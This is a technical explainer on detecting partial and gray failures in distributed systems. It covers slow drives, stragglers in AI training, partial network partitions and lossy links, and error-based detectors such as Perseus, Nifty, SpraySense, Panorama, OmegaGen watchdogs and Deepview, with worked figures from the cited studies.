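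Detection time also matters. At this annual rate, if every slow machine stays in service for a month before someone finds it, 0.085 percent of machines are slow at any moment, and a request sent to 100 machines has about an 8 percent chance of reaching a slow one. If detection takes ten minutes, the chance is about 1 in 50,000.

### Comparing latency with load

IASO depends on timeouts, and a drive that is three times too slow may never cause one. Alibaba also could not use IASO as designed, because the company doesn't alter its customers' software. Lu and colleagues first tried a simpler method, flagging any drive that took twice as long as the median drive in its machine for more than half of a five-minute period. Engineers needed two hours to tune the settings for one cluster of about 300 machines, but those settings failed on another cluster that ran the same service on the same drive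 models.

Their final system, Perseus, predicts how slow a drive should be under its current load. It records each drive's average write time and the amount of data written every 15 seconds for three hours each night. It plots one against the other for all the drives in a machine, discards the points far from the main group, and fits a curve to the rest. It discards the outliers because a slow drive's own measurements would otherwise raise the curve. Without this step, Perseus found only half of the slow drives.

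Perseus draws two lines above the curve. The upper line should sit above 99.9 percent of normal variation, and the lower line above 95 percent. Perseus divides each measured write time by the limit for that load. If a write takes 300 microseconds and the limit is 100, the ratio is 3. When ratios stay above 1 for much of a five-minute window, Perseus records a slow event.

A single slow event proves little about a drive, because on a bad day 6,000 drives have at least one. Perseus gives each drive points every night, based on how slow it was and for how long, and adds them up over 15 days. A drive that runs at a ratio of 3 for 90 minutes a night gets 10 points a night and passes the alarm level of 40 on the fifth night. A drive that runs at a ratio above 5 for two hours in one night gets 100 points and triggers the alarm at once.

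Lu and colleagues compared the methods on records from about 41,000 drives, of which engineers or manufacturers had confirmed 315 as slow:

| Method | Slow drives found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit chosen by engineers | 2% | 100% |
| Limit based on the spread of write times | 52% | 100% |
| Multiple of the median drive in the machine | 57% | 98% |
| IASO, adapted | 24% | 48% |
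| Perseus | 100% | 99% |

The comparison favours Perseus, which had itself found 304 of the 315 slow drives. Any slow drives that it missed and nobody else reported count as healthy. The comparison is also unfair to IASO, which was designed to judge whole machines and had to be adapted to work without real timeouts. Even so, these biases do not easily explain the fixed limit's 2 percent. Outside the test, removing the drives that Perseus flagged shortened the slowest writes on their machines, and the time that only one write in 10,000 exceeded fell by 48 percent.

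All these methods fail when the peers are slow too. If the adapter that connects all the drives in a machine breaks, every drive slows down and the curve moves up with them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and were looking into comparing machines with each other. Hadoop's defence had the same weakness, because it compared tasks that were all waiting for the same card.

### The cost of removing the wrong machine

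A detector that watches tens of thousands of healthy components must very rarely flag one by mistake. If Perseus had misjudged 1 percent of the healthy drives in the test, it would have raised about 400 false alarms, more than the number of slow drives. Its actual precision corresponds to about three false alarms. The operator with the very high limit considers false alarms as bad as missed faults, and often worse, because people who learn to ignore false alarms also ignore real ones.

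When the detector acts automatically, a mistake also reduces redundancy. A three-machine ZooKeeper cluster needs two working machines, so if a detector wrongly removes one, the next crash stops the service. This is why IASO isolates only one program at a time. By default it restarts the program and removes it from any leader role, but leaves the machine and its other programs running. A program that uses only memory can keep running beside one that is stuck on a slow disk. Panda and colleagues confirmed nine false alarms. In some other cases the slowness had disappeared by the time engineers looked, so they couldn't tell whether the alarm had been right.

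An alarm can correctly identify a slow drive and still lead engineers to the wrong repair. Of the 315 slow drives at Alibaba, 252 had nothing wrong with them. In two clusters, the operating system kept interrupting the processor cores that managed certain drives, which made 216 drives slow. In a third, each machine had 76 disks, and the software assigned each disk to a thread by dividing the disk's number by the number of working disks and taking the remainder. When engineers took one broken disk offline, the divisor became 75, so disks 0 and 75 both had remainder 0. They shared a thread and slowed each other down. Replacing these two disks would not have helped, and taking them offline would have made other disks share a thread. Lu and colleagues fixed both problems in software.

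### Training jobs that wait for every machine

Waiting for the slowest part especially slows the training of large AI models, because the wait recurs at every step. In synchronous training, which is common, each machine processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The machines then combine their results, and none can begin the next step until all have contributed.

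Suppose 1,000 machines each need 10 seconds for a step of a job, and one slows to 13 seconds. Every step now takes 13 seconds because the others must wait for it. The job runs at 77 percent of its former speed, as if 230 machines had disappeared, although no machine has stopped and every result is correct.

The slow machine is also easy to miss, for the same reason as in Hadoop. The other 999 machines finish their work in 10 seconds and then wait 3 seconds, so all 1,000 have a step time of 13 seconds. A detector has to measure how long each machine works before it starts waiting. Even that measurement can mislead when a large model is itself divided among machines that pass results to each other, since a machine may start late only because another sent its results late.

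A job can slow down even when no machine is slower than the others. If each of the 1,000 machines pauses for 3 seconds in one step out of 1,000, at random, then 63 percent of steps contain a pause and the job runs about 19 percent longer. Removing any one machine doesn't help, so the engineers have to find out what causes the pauses.

Replacing a slow machine usually means stopping the job and restarting it from the last saved copy of the model. If this takes 15 minutes, including redoing the work lost since the copy was saved, a job running at 77 percent speed loses the same amount of time in about 65 minutes, so a restart saves time only if the slowness would have lasted longer than that. If the detector has picked a healthy machine, the restart wastes 250 machine-hours and the job is just as slow afterward.

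## Network faults that affect only some pairs of machines

Two healthy machines can be unable to exchange messages because of a fault in the network between them. Comparing each machine with its peers, as IASO does, helps little here because no machine is faulty, and whether one looks healthy depends on where the observer is.

In a complete partition, the network splits into two groups with no contact between them. With three machines, A, B and C, this happens, for example, when C loses its links to both A and B. In a partial partition, A and B can't reach each other, but C can still reach both. In a one-way partition, messages travel from A to B but not from B to A.

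The standard way to handle a complete partition is to let a group act only if it contains a majority of all the machines. Two separate groups can never both have a majority, so if C is cut off from A and B, A and B carry on and C stops. The rule fails in a partial partition where A and B can each reach C but not each other, because A and C form a majority, and so do B and C.

### What an election and a health check conclude

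*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in a small MongoDB database with three machines. A was the leader, B held a copy of the data, and C was an arbiter, which stored no data and only voted in elections. The link between A and B failed, but both could still reach C. B stopped receiving A's heartbeats and called an election, which it won with C's vote because it was the only candidate. C then told A to step down. After missing three heartbeats from B, A called an election and won with C's vote, and C told B to step down. The leadership alternated between A and B until the link recovered, and MongoDB served no requests during the elections.

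A and B correctly detected that they could not reach each other. The mistake was to conclude that A had failed because B could not reach it. C was in contact with A throughout, but the election rules did not take that into account.

A health check can also treat a leader as healthy when the machines it leads can't reach it. Many systems use ZooKeeper to choose a leader. Each machine creates a numbered file there, and the machine with the lowest number leads. ZooKeeper deletes a machine's file only when that machine's heartbeats stop. If the leader loses contact with all the other machines in its cluster but ZooKeeper can still reach everyone, the other machines stop working because they have no leader. ZooKeeper still receives the leader's heartbeats, so it never triggers an election.

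*Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure in the messaging systems ActiveMQ and Kafka that leaves the cluster unavailable until somebody repairs the network. It is a gray failure in the strict sense, because the monitor, ZooKeeper, reports that the leader is healthy when none of the machines that depend on the leader can use it. Kafka's developers later stopped using ZooKeeper, partly because its record of which machines were alive could differ from the cluster's.

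One-way partitions defeat heartbeats even more directly, because a heartbeat tests only whether a machine can send messages. In one case that Alquraan and colleagues cite, a main server received none of the packets sent to it, but its heartbeats still reached the standby server, so the standby never took over. One-way faults mostly harm programs that send messages without waiting for an acknowledgement. TCP needs traffic in both directions, so a one-way fault breaks the connection entirely and both ends detect the failure.

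### What two studies of partitions found

Alquraan and colleagues examined 136 failures that network partitions caused in 25 widely used systems. They took 88 of the failures from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a testing project, and produced the other 32 themselves with a tool that cuts connections. In 90 percent of the failures, users received no error or warning. In 27 percent the system lost data, and in 21 percent the damage outlasted the partition. Partial partitions caused 29 percent of the failures, and one-way partitions caused three, or 2 percent.

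In 83 percent of the cases, a network partition and three or fewer further events were enough to cause the failure. The further events were usually ordinary ones, such as a read or a write. In 13 percent of the cases, the partition alone was enough.

The same group at the University of Waterloo then studied partial partitions separately. *Toward a Generic Fault Tolerance Technique for Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2020) covers 12 systems, and the group's technical report, *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, details 51 failures. Users got no warning in 84 percent of these failures, and 24 percent caused data loss. In 69 percent, three or fewer events besides the partition were enough to cause the failure. All 51 failures could result from cutting a single machine off from some of the others.

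In one of these failures, the database HBase lost data without any machine breaking. HBase's servers keep logs of recent writes in the file system HDFS, and a master keeps track of the logs. If a server loses contact with the master but not with HDFS, the master treats it as dead and gives its logs to other servers. The old server is still running, though, and may start a new log. The master has no record of this new log, so the cluster loses every write in it.

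These percentages are shares of bug reports. When software handles a partition correctly, nobody files a report, so the studies can't show how often a partition leads to lost data. Both teams also left out reports marked as minor, which raises the share of serious failures. Alfatafta and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 13 percentage points, but this assumes a random sample, and 17 of their 51 cases come from one search engine, Elasticsearch. The studies are much better evidence that the flaws were easy to find. Five machines were enough to reproduce every failure in the 2020 study, and three were enough for about three-quarters.

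The causes of partial partitions include wrong firewall settings, network upgrades, unreliable links between switches, and a lost connection between two data centres that can both still reach a third. Software can also cause them, even when the physical network is working. Google's cloud used one mechanism to announce a new virtual machine within its own zone and another to announce it to other zones. When the second failed, machines in the same zone could reach the new one, but machines in other zones could not. Alkhatib and colleagues also list outages at Amazon, Lyft and Cloudflare, where a partly working switch led to a six-hour outage in 2020. Nobody seems to have measured how common partial partitions are, since the often-quoted rates, such as one partition every four days in a Californian research network, cover network partitions in general.

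### Four defences and what they cost

Alfatafta and colleagues read the source code of eight systems that try to survive partial partitions, and found four kinds of defence.

MongoDB's developers changed the voting so that a machine that receives a call for an election first checks whether it can reach the current leader, and ignores the call if it can. In the three-machine example, C would not vote for B, and A would stay in charge. This stops the endless elections, although B is of no use until the link recovers. Elasticsearch applied the same rule to copying data, and it made data unavailable. One machine reported that it couldn't reach the machine meant to receive a copy, but the master ignored the report because it could reach that machine.

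When HBase's master can't reach a server, it instead renames the server's data directory so that the server can no longer write there. This prevents the data loss described above, but it works only for HBase's own storage, and engineers would need a different technique for every other mechanism.

When a machine running the messaging system RabbitMQ loses contact with another, it queries the rest to check whether they can still reach the missing one. If any of them can, the machine that sent the query may pause itself, depending on the settings. Alfatafta and colleagues tested this on 15 machines by cutting one off from 13 others and leaving the last in contact with all of them. In a typical run 12 machines paused, although pausing only the isolated machine would have been enough, because each of the 13 had also lost contact with a machine that the last one could still reach.

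VoltDB, another database, looks for the largest group of machines that can all reach each other and shuts down the rest. If the surviving group lacks even one piece of the data, the whole database shuts down. Suppose that a cluster of 100 machines holds 1,000 pieces of data, each stored on three machines chosen at random, and that ten machines shut down. The chance that a given piece had all its copies on those ten is

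(10 × 9 × 8) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 1 in 1,350

With 1,000 pieces, the chance that at least one is missing is about 52 percent. This agrees with the estimate by Alfatafta and colleagues, who put the risk of a complete shutdown above 50 percent when a tenth of the machines are isolated and at 90 percent when a fifth are, even though all the machines that shut down had been working.

*MultiPaxos Made Complete*, a later paper on how groups of machines agree, is more optimistic about elections. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) argues that a well-designed failure detector is enough to get through partial partitions without extra overhead. In its example, four of five machines can reach only the fifth, E, and the old leader is one of the four. Only E can assemble a majority, but E still receives the old leader's heartbeats and has no reason to stand for election. The solution is that calls for an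 election from the other machines make E ignore the old leader. E then stops counting any leader as alive and can stand itself. (The paper's caption names A as the new leader, which looks like a slip, since A and E are only two machines out of five.)

This restores a leader but doesn't reconnect any machines. *Live SMR in Partitionable Networks* (2022) also shows that no protocol can guarantee that the working machines reach agreement if just one of them may have faulty incoming or outgoing links, even if all the others eventually have fast, reliable connections.

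### Nifty's detour

By definition, a partial partition leaves an indirect route open. Alfatafta and colleagues therefore built Nifty, a software layer that runs beneath the database or messaging system and sends traffic around the broken link.

Every machine in the cluster runs a Nifty process, which sends a heartbeat to every other machine five times a second. After three missed heartbeats, or about 0.6 seconds, the receiving process marks the link as broken. Each heartbeat also carries a list of how many steps the sender needs to reach every other machine. In the three-machine example, C's list shows that B is one step away, so A can reach B in two steps through C.

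A packet carries the network address of its destination and the hardware address of the next device on its path. Nifty leaves B's network address on the packet but replaces the hardware address with C's. When the packet arrives at C, Nifty changes the hardware address to B's and sends the packet on. The database needs no changes. Nifty sends heartbeats frequently because it has to find the detour before the database's own failure detector reacts.

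Alfatafta and colleagues tested Nifty with six systems, using a partition that left one machine as the only bridge between two halves of the cluster. Four of the six stopped completely without Nifty, but all six kept running with it, and five lost only 2 to 7 percent of their throughput. The sixth, HDFS, lost up to 45 percent because it keeps copies of each file on both sides, and the bridge had to carry them across. Alkhatib and colleagues later restored HDFS to about its normal speed by changing it to use Nifty's information about which machines were on which side and to keep all the copies of new data on one side or on the bridge.

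On a healthy network, Nifty had no noticeable effect on these small clusters and reduced throughput by 3.5 percent on 100 machines. But the number of heartbeats grows with the square of the number of machines. A hundred machines send about 50,000 a second in total, and 5,000 machines would send 125 million. Alfatafta and colleagues accept that the design won't work for clusters of thousands of machines.

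Nifty can't repair a complete partition, because no route is left between the two sides. It works only inside a single data centre because it depends on rewriting hardware addresses, so it doesn't help when two data centres lose contact. It runs on a system's own machines, not on its clients, so it can't reroute traffic for a client that can't reach one of those machines.

It would also miss a link that works most of the time. A link that loses 2 percent of packets at random drops three heartbeats in a row about once every seven hours, and the next heartbeat to arrive clears the fault.

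### Links that lose only some packets

Dirt on a fibre connector, a failing optical transceiver or a faulty memory cell in a switch can make a link lose or corrupt a small share of its packets. Corrupted packets are usually lost too, because the receiver checks each packet and discards damaged ones. Some faults in a switch's logic affect only packets on certain paths, or appear only under certain loads. Krebs, Amir and colleagues (2026) note in *SpraySense* that a switch's own counters may not record these losses. When they don't, the software that manages the network treats the link as healthy and keeps using it, possibly indefinitely.

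Networks for training large AI models are especially exposed to small faults. Their switches often spread the packets of each transfer over all available paths to balance the load, so a single faulty link carries part of nearly every transfer. Krebs and colleagues simulated a network with eight paths in which one link lost 3 percent of its packets. Each affected transfer lost only 0.375 percent of its packets, but the slowest 1 percent of the exchanges in which machines combine their results took at least 14.7 percent longer than they would have without the fault.

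Engineers can send test packets along every path to find links that drop some packets, but a link that loses 1 percent of packets passes 99 tests out of 100. In a simulated network with 64 paths between switches, finding one such link took an average of 7.9 million test packets. Test packets also differ from real traffic in size and structure, so they can miss a fault that affects only real traffic.

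### How SpraySense finds the faulty link

SpraySense counts the packets of real transfers. It is designed for networks with two levels of switches, where servers connect to leaf switches and each leaf switch connects to all the spine switches. A packet between two leaves therefore passes through one spine. If a transfer of N packets spreads evenly over k spines, the receiving leaf should get about N/k packets from each. If a link on one path loses a share p of its packets, the leaf will get about p × N/k fewer packets from that spine.

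The counts vary even in a healthy network, so SpraySense reports a fault only when the count from a spine falls below

N/k − s × √(N/k)

where s sets how sensitive the test is. The square root is there because random variation grows more slowly than the count itself. Suppose that each packet takes a random path, and that one link loses 1.5 percent. With 10,000 packets per path, the count typically varies by about 100, and the fault removes 150, which is too close to tell apart reliably. With 90,000 packets per path, the variation is about 300 and the fault removes 1,350.

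Many real switches send each packet to the less busy of two randomly chosen paths, which makes the packet counts more even across paths. In Krebs and colleagues' tests with this method, 7,000 packets per path were enough to detect a 1.5 percent loss without missed faults or false alarms. Detecting a 1 percent loss took 20,000 packets per path, and detecting a 0.5 percent loss took 60,000.

A low count from one spine suggests a fault in either the link going up to the spine or the one coming down. If a transfer from leaf 1 to leaf 2 loses packets through spine 2, and so does a transfer from leaf 2 to leaf 3, the only link they share is the one between leaf 2 and spine 2. A central monitor can therefore attribute the losses to that link, and the network can route around it.

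In real networks, the packet counts become uneven even without a hidden fault, because some links are always out of service and transfers that share only some of their paths push each other's packets onto the remaining ones. To prevent this, each leaf switch gives one transfer at a time the highest priority, so that it spreads that transfer's packets as if there were no other traffic. In simulations, this step eliminated false alarms, which were common without it, and slowed the other transfers by only 0.25 percent.

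Krebs and colleagues tested SpraySense on a small network of eight leaves and eight spines, which they emulated on real switches. They ran the same exchange 20 times and made one link drop 1 percent of its packets just before the twelfth run. SpraySense reported the fault as soon as that run ended, while the packet rates at the switch's ports showed no distinctive change. For a network with 64 spines, which would serve about 8,000 AI processors, they estimate that SpraySense would find a 1.5 percent loss within one training step of Llama-3 70B, a language model from Meta, and a 0.5 percent loss within five. They extrapolated these times from the small network and supported them with simulations of larger ones.

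The method depends on several features of training networks. The sender must announce the size of each transfer in advance, and transfers must be large, although the switches can add up several smaller ones. The network must also normally lose no packets, so that every loss points to a fault. Networks with three levels of switches would need a more complicated scheme, which the researchers have only outlined.

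SpraySense can't test links that no transfer uses. It also becomes less accurate when many links fail together, because senders retransmit the lost packets and the extra copies raise the low counts. With 2 of 16 links faulty, it missed some faults but flagged no healthy links.

It also can't find a fault on the link between a server and its leaf switch. Every packet of a transfer crosses that link, so a loss there doesn't make any spine's count lower than the others'. Krebs and colleagues suggest finding these faults by counting surplus packets and requests for retransmission, but they have not tested the idea.

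## Detecting a failure from the errors its users meet

SpraySense finds a faulty link by counting packets of real traffic. Programs can supply similar evidence about each other, because a requester (a component that calls another) can detect whether it gets a proper answer. When ZooKeeper's leader got stuck while its heartbeats continued, several requesters had such evidence. Many requests from a Cassandra database to ZooKeeper timed out, and the database's own unserved requests piled up. Followers that requested a snapshot, a full copy of the leader's data, got errors and could not continue.

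Code that receives an error usually handles it without reporting it. It may retry, close the connection, use a cached answer or exit. Huang and colleagues describe a ZooKeeper follower that loads the leader's snapshot and then checks for an expected signature. If the signature is wrong, the follower writes a warning in its own log and closes the connection. Programmers write code this way partly because they follow a common design rule that components should hide their inner workings and handle their own failures, and partly because they lack a convenient place to send reports. A central service can collect the logs, but engineers usually compare them only once they are troubleshooting an outage.

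At Amazon, programmers add some of this reporting by hand. Amazon Builders' Library's *Instrumenting distributed systems for operational visibility* recommends recording how each component perceives the others, as well as what each measures about itself. In its example, the code that records all this is quite a bit longer than the short product-lookup function it is added to. O'Shea's *Building dashboards for operational visibility* describes displays that show a team how the services it depends on are behaving, as measured by the team's own service. O'Shea also warns that any process that relies on people to check such displays will fail, so Amazon sets automatic alarms on the most important measurements.

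### How Panorama collects reports

Panorama, which Huang and colleagues built in 2018, adds the reporting automatically. Its tool analyzes a system's source code to find places where one process or thread calls another. Programmers first have to specify which functions make such calls. Each of four systems needed between 16 and 65 of these annotations. HDFS needed 65, which took one of the researchers about a day and a half. The analysis takes less than ten seconds.

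The tool inserts short pieces of code, called hooks, near these calls to report what happened. Most hooks go into the code that handles errors. That code may handle both network errors and local disk errors, so the tool labels each error that comes from a call with the name of the component called. The hook reports only labelled errors. The tool also looks for checks on the content of a reply, such as the signature check. If the program raises an error because the sum of two numbers is too large, and only one of them came from the called component, the tool inserts no hook, since the other number may be the wrong one.

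Successful calls are evidence too, but they are so frequent that the tool merges success hooks that are close together. Each report gives the time, the observer, the component observed, its apparent health and the context (what the observer was doing).

A separate Panorama process runs beside each monitored process and keeps the reports in a local in-memory observation store. When a store receives its first report about a component, it sends the report to all the other stores. Stores that don't need reports about that component opt out, and the rest continue to exchange them. Sending a report to another store takes about 0.8 milliseconds. Reports expire after a set time, so old problems don't make a recovered component appear unhealthy.

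### How reports become a verdict

Panorama judges a component's health by a majority rule in two stages, first within each observer's reports and then across observers. The simplest rule would be to believe the latest report, but a component with intermittent errors would then often pass as healthy. Declaring a component unhealthy after any recent bad report could let one observer with a problem of its own make a healthy component look unhealthy.

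Suppose that three followers report on a leader in the same context, and that Panorama considers the last four reports from each:

| Follower | Reports, newest first | Result for this follower |
|---|---|---|
| A | healthy, unhealthy, unhealthy, healthy | Unhealthy |
| B | unhealthy, healthy, healthy, healthy | Unhealthy |
| C | healthy, healthy, healthy, healthy | Healthy |

An observer's result is unhealthy if its latest report is unhealthy or if no more than half of its reports are healthy. A's latest report is healthy, but only two of its four are. B's latest report is unhealthy, which is enough. Two of the three followers therefore count against the leader, and the verdict is unhealthy. If all of A's reports had been healthy, B would have been outvoted and the leader would have passed. (In the real system the number of reports varies, because Panorama stops looking back a few reports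 after the status changes.)

Panorama assesses a component separately in each context, which matters when the component has only partly failed. A stuck leader may reject every write and still answer every read. If nine requests in ten are reads, a single vote over all requests would classify the leader as healthy. When Huang and colleagues reproduced a ZooKeeper failure that mainly affected writes, the error rate of a client that mixed reads and writes fluctuated, while Panorama reported the leader as unhealthy throughout. The contexts in the reports also pointed to the faulty thread, which converts the leader's data into a form it can send or store.

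### What Panorama found

Huang and colleagues tested Panorama on 20 machines, with 15 gray failures that had caused serious disruption in real deployments of ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. It detected all 15 in between 0.2 and 7 seconds, according to Adrian Colyer's review of their paper. The detectors they compared it with, including Falcon and the systems' own, caught only one, after 86 seconds. Those detectors were built mainly to catch crashes, so the result is better evidence of the limits of heartbeats than of how Panorama would compare with another detector designed for gray failures.

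Panorama rarely raised false alarms in normal operation. Over 25 hours, it gave 797,219 verdicts on a ZooKeeper cluster under constant load, and 705 of them (0.088 percent) were unhealthy. All 705 came in the first 22 seconds, while the cluster was starting up and unstable. The cluster had no serious faults during the test, and 25 hours on one small system is a short trial for a tool meant to monitor thousands of machines.

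The hooks increased response times and reduced throughput by less than 3 percent each. A ZooKeeper write, for example, took 1,475 microseconds instead of 1,435. Most hooks are in code that runs only after an error, and Panorama merges frequent reports and sends them in batches. Without the merging and batching, the overhead rose to as much as 18 percent.

### When a queue hides the failure

An early version of Panorama missed a ZooKeeper failure. In the original incident, applications were timing out while waiting for locks, and an engineer noticed that each client had opened far more connections than usual. The cause was a corrupted packet, although the failure looked like a bug in the client software.

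The machines encrypted their traffic to each other, and the encryption software occasionally corrupted data. Linux normally catches corrupted packets by comparing their contents with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. These packets had one checksum for the packet and another for the encrypted message inside, and Linux did not check the inner one in the mode the operators were using. A corrupted message reached the ZooKeeper leader with the wrong length for a piece of text. The leader ran out of memory trying to reserve that much, which stopped the thread that does the first step of processing for every request. The heartbeat thread kept running, so the followers never held an election.

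Panorama had a hook in the thread that passes requests to the stopped thread, but that thread only adds each request to a queue, without waiting for it to be processed. Adding requests still worked, so the hook kept reporting success. It would have reported a failure only when the queue was full, and the queue had room for about 2.1 billion requests. At 1,000 requests a second, the queue would have taken about 25 days to fill.

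Huang and colleagues then examined how components call each other in several systems, and found four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | What the requester can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request and reply | A ZooKeeper follower asks the leader for a snapshot | Errors, timeouts and faulty replies |
| Queue for requests | ZooKeeper's first processing thread takes its work from a queue | Usually only that the queue accepted the request |
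| Queue for replies | Cassandra asks several replicas for a summary of their data and stores the replies until it has enough | Some problems, but less directly |
| Queues for both | A ZooKeeper follower forwards a write to the leader and later queues the leader's instruction to commit it | Least of all |

Direct calls and request queues are both very common. ZooKeeper often uses direct calls, while Cassandra uses request queues more. A queue makes a success report unreliable, but an error still means something is wrong, so queues lead to missed failures rather than false alarms.

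To fix this, Panorama reports on such requests twice. When a request enters a queue, a hook reports the status PENDING, which is weak evidence that the other component is healthy. A second hook, where the program receives the outcome, reports healthy or unhealthy. If a healthy report arrives, Panorama ignores the PENDING report that came before it. If PENDING reports build up past a limit, they count as unhealthy. In the corrupted-packet incident, requests would have kept entering the queue without an outcome, because the thread that should have removed them had stopped.

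PENDING also helps with direct calls that never return. A thread stuck in such a call can't reach a hook placed after it, but a PENDING report made before the call remains in the store. If the tool can't find where the program checks the outcome, perhaps because the programmer forgot to write the check, it doesn't insert a PENDING hook, because even successful requests would stay pending forever. Panorama can still miss a failure there.

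Engineers can also monitor the queue itself. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends recording the queue's length whenever a program adds or removes an item, and how long each item waited. Only the length would have helped with the stopped ZooKeeper thread, because a program can't record an item's waiting time until the item leaves the queue.

### When requesters are wrong, or can't tell

A requester with a problem of its own can wrongly report that the component it calls is unhealthy. When Huang and colleagues overloaded one ZooKeeper follower, it repeatedly reported that the leader was unhealthy, but the other observers' reports outweighed it. After they overloaded many followers, however, Panorama declared the healthy leader unhealthy. The majority rule works only while most observers are healthy, and a sudden burst of load or a shared network fault can affect most of them at once.

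Panorama also assumes that components trust each other, so it has no defence against one that sends false reports. The "users" whose errors it collects are other parts of the same system, because outside customers are not trusted to send reports. Panorama can therefore miss a fault between the system and its customers.

Panorama also does not trace errors to their causes. Suppose a website calls a database, which calls a storage server, and the storage server fails. The database reports the storage server, and the website reports the database. Both reports describe real errors, but restarting the database would not help. Huang and colleagues planned to add information about causes and to connect Panorama's verdicts to automatic recovery.

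Another objection, from a reader's comment on Colyer's review, is that Panorama detects only errors and timeouts and so misses a component that is slowing down. This is true as long as the slow replies arrive before the requester's timeout, because they then count as successes. Detecting slow disks therefore needs a different method, such as comparing each disk with its peers.

### Checks that imitate the component's own work

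Some failures produce no error that a requester can see. In one HBase failure, a blocked thread held a lock that the database needed to start a new log of recent writes. The old logs grew enormous, but a detector that watched clients' requests reported nothing.

Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) included that detector in a test described in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*. They reproduced 22 real failures in six systems, where part of a process had broken while the process kept running. The client detector, which they modelled on the observers in Panorama, a project Huang also worked on, missed 15 of them. It watched only the responses that clients received, whereas Panorama also places hooks between the threads of a process, so Panorama itself might have done better.

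One alternative is a watchdog, a set of checks that run inside the process and imitate its work. A tool called OmegaGen generates the checks. It finds the code that runs continuously and keeps the operations that depend on the program's environment, such as writing to a disk, using the network or waiting for a lock. It leaves out operations like sorting a list, because engineers can test those before release. A separate thread runs the checks alongside the main program.

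The checks use copies of the data the program is handling, since many failures occur only with particular data. If the program is writing a record to disk, the check writes a copy to a test file in the same directory, so a bad disk will affect both writes. The watchdog reports a fault if a check produces an error or takes more than four seconds. It also compares each check's duration with that check's recent average, to catch operations that are slowing down.

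The watchdogs caught 20 of the 22 failures, including a stuck ZooKeeper leader like the one described earlier, in a median of 4.2 seconds. For 11 of the 20, they identified the exact instruction at fault. The client detector could at best identify the faulty process, and in one HBase case it flagged a healthy one. In a Cassandra failure, a bad disk stopped the thread that records writes. The watchdog's check hit the fault 3.7 seconds before the main program did, while the client detector took more than seven minutes to detect the failure.

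But the client detector caught one failure that the watchdog missed. Yarn, a program that assigns work to machines, gave an application to a new machine whose network address it couldn't look up, and retried forever. OmegaGen had created no check for the faulty code, because the code mainly built a data structure and looked safe. The client detector reported the failure after seven seconds, because it didn't depend on identifying the faulty code.

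Both methods are poor at detecting wrong results that raise no error. Lou and colleagues studied a separate sample of 100 failures and found that 15 were silent, including lost data and a web server that returned an image when asked for a program file. A detector has to check the content of the answer to catch these failures, as an automated checker of AI output does.

Watchdogs also slow systems down more than Panorama's hooks do. They reduced throughput by 5.0 to 6.6 percent and increased average response times by 9 to 12 percent. They raised no false alarms in a calm 12-hour run, but under heavier load or brief, harmless faults, up to 0.73 percent of checks on ZooKeeper produced one. For a check that runs every second, that is about 26 false alarms an hour. Lou and colleagues therefore had the watchdog repeat a failed check or try the affected feature before raising an alarm, which reduced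 ZooKeeper's rate to at most 0.01 percent, or about nine false alarms a day for each check.

During testing, a watchdog also found a previously unknown bug in the latest version of ZooKeeper. The cluster sometimes hung and new requests timed out, although the administrator's tool showed the leader working. The leader was writing out its access rules while holding a lock, much as the stuck leader had done with other data. The developers had fixed the earlier bug but overlooked this one. Engineers can find some of these bugs before release by causing faults on purpose. Wu, Pan and Huang (2024) did this with the latest releases of six systems and found 20 new bugs, which they reported in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*.

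### Pooling failures from many users

Panorama and OmegaGen need access to a program's code. Deepview, Azure's system for tracing virtual disk failures, needs only a list of crashed virtual machines and a map of the components each one used. It can therefore find faults in network switches, and in storage clusters without information about their inner workings.

It works from a simple product. If components fail independently, then for machines in one compute cluster that use one storage cluster,

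share of machines that don't crash ≈ *p*(compute) × *p*(network) × *p*(storage)

where each *p* is the probability that the component is working for a given machine. Suppose that two compute clusters both use storage clusters S1 and S2 over the same network. In both compute clusters, 10 percent of the machines that use S1 crash, and none of those that use S2 do. The machines that use S2 show that the network and both compute clusters are fine, so *p* for S1 must be 0.9.

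If 10 percent of machines crash on all four routes, the equations have several solutions. The network could be at fault, or both storage clusters, or both compute clusters. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that several independent failures rarely happen within the same hour, so Deepview prefers the explanation with the fewest faulty components, which here is the network. (It takes logarithms to turn the products into sums and then uses lasso regression, a statistical method that sets most of the estimates to zero.)

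Deepview then has to separate weak faults from noise. In one case, a misconfigured storage cluster crashed about ten virtual machines an hour. Deepview estimated its failure probability at 34 percent, and those of two healthy compute clusters at 4.7 and 0.2 percent. It tests whether each component is worse than the average for its region. A result like the storage cluster's would almost never arise by chance, while results like the compute clusters' would arise more than half the time, so Deepview flagged only the storage cluster. It sets a stricter standard when it runs many tests, to limit false alarms. One region had 288 components, and if each test had a 1 percent chance of flagging a healthy component, a single round would produce about three false alarms.

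Zhang and colleagues tested Deepview on records of 42 past incidents. It found every faulty component, and 90 percent of the components it flagged were at fault. They acknowledge that the 90 percent figure may be too high because they tested only periods in which something had gone wrong. In production, Deepview finds a fault in under ten minutes, whereas engineers had often needed hours to find gray failures. That is much slower than Panorama's seven seconds, and because Deepview relies on crashes, it can detect a fault only after customers have been harmed. It also narrows the fault only to a cluster, a rack's switch or a layer of the network, so engineers need other tools to find the broken part.

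A company with less data can count errors by source. AWS's *Detecting gray failures with outlier detection in Amazon CloudWatch Contributor Insights* gives an example with 50 servers, one of which has a faulty disk and can't process requests but still passes its health checks. The overall error rate is only 2 percent, but when engineers group the errors by server, the faulty one has nearly 20 times as many as any other.

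AWS suggests an alarm when one server causes at least 70 percent of all errors, but says that the right threshold depends on the size of the group. In this example, 70 percent would be too high, because a faulty server that makes 20 errors for every one on each of the other 49 causes only 29 percent of the total (20 out of 69). A practical alarm also needs a minimum number of errors, because a server that makes the only error in an hour has a share of 100 percent.

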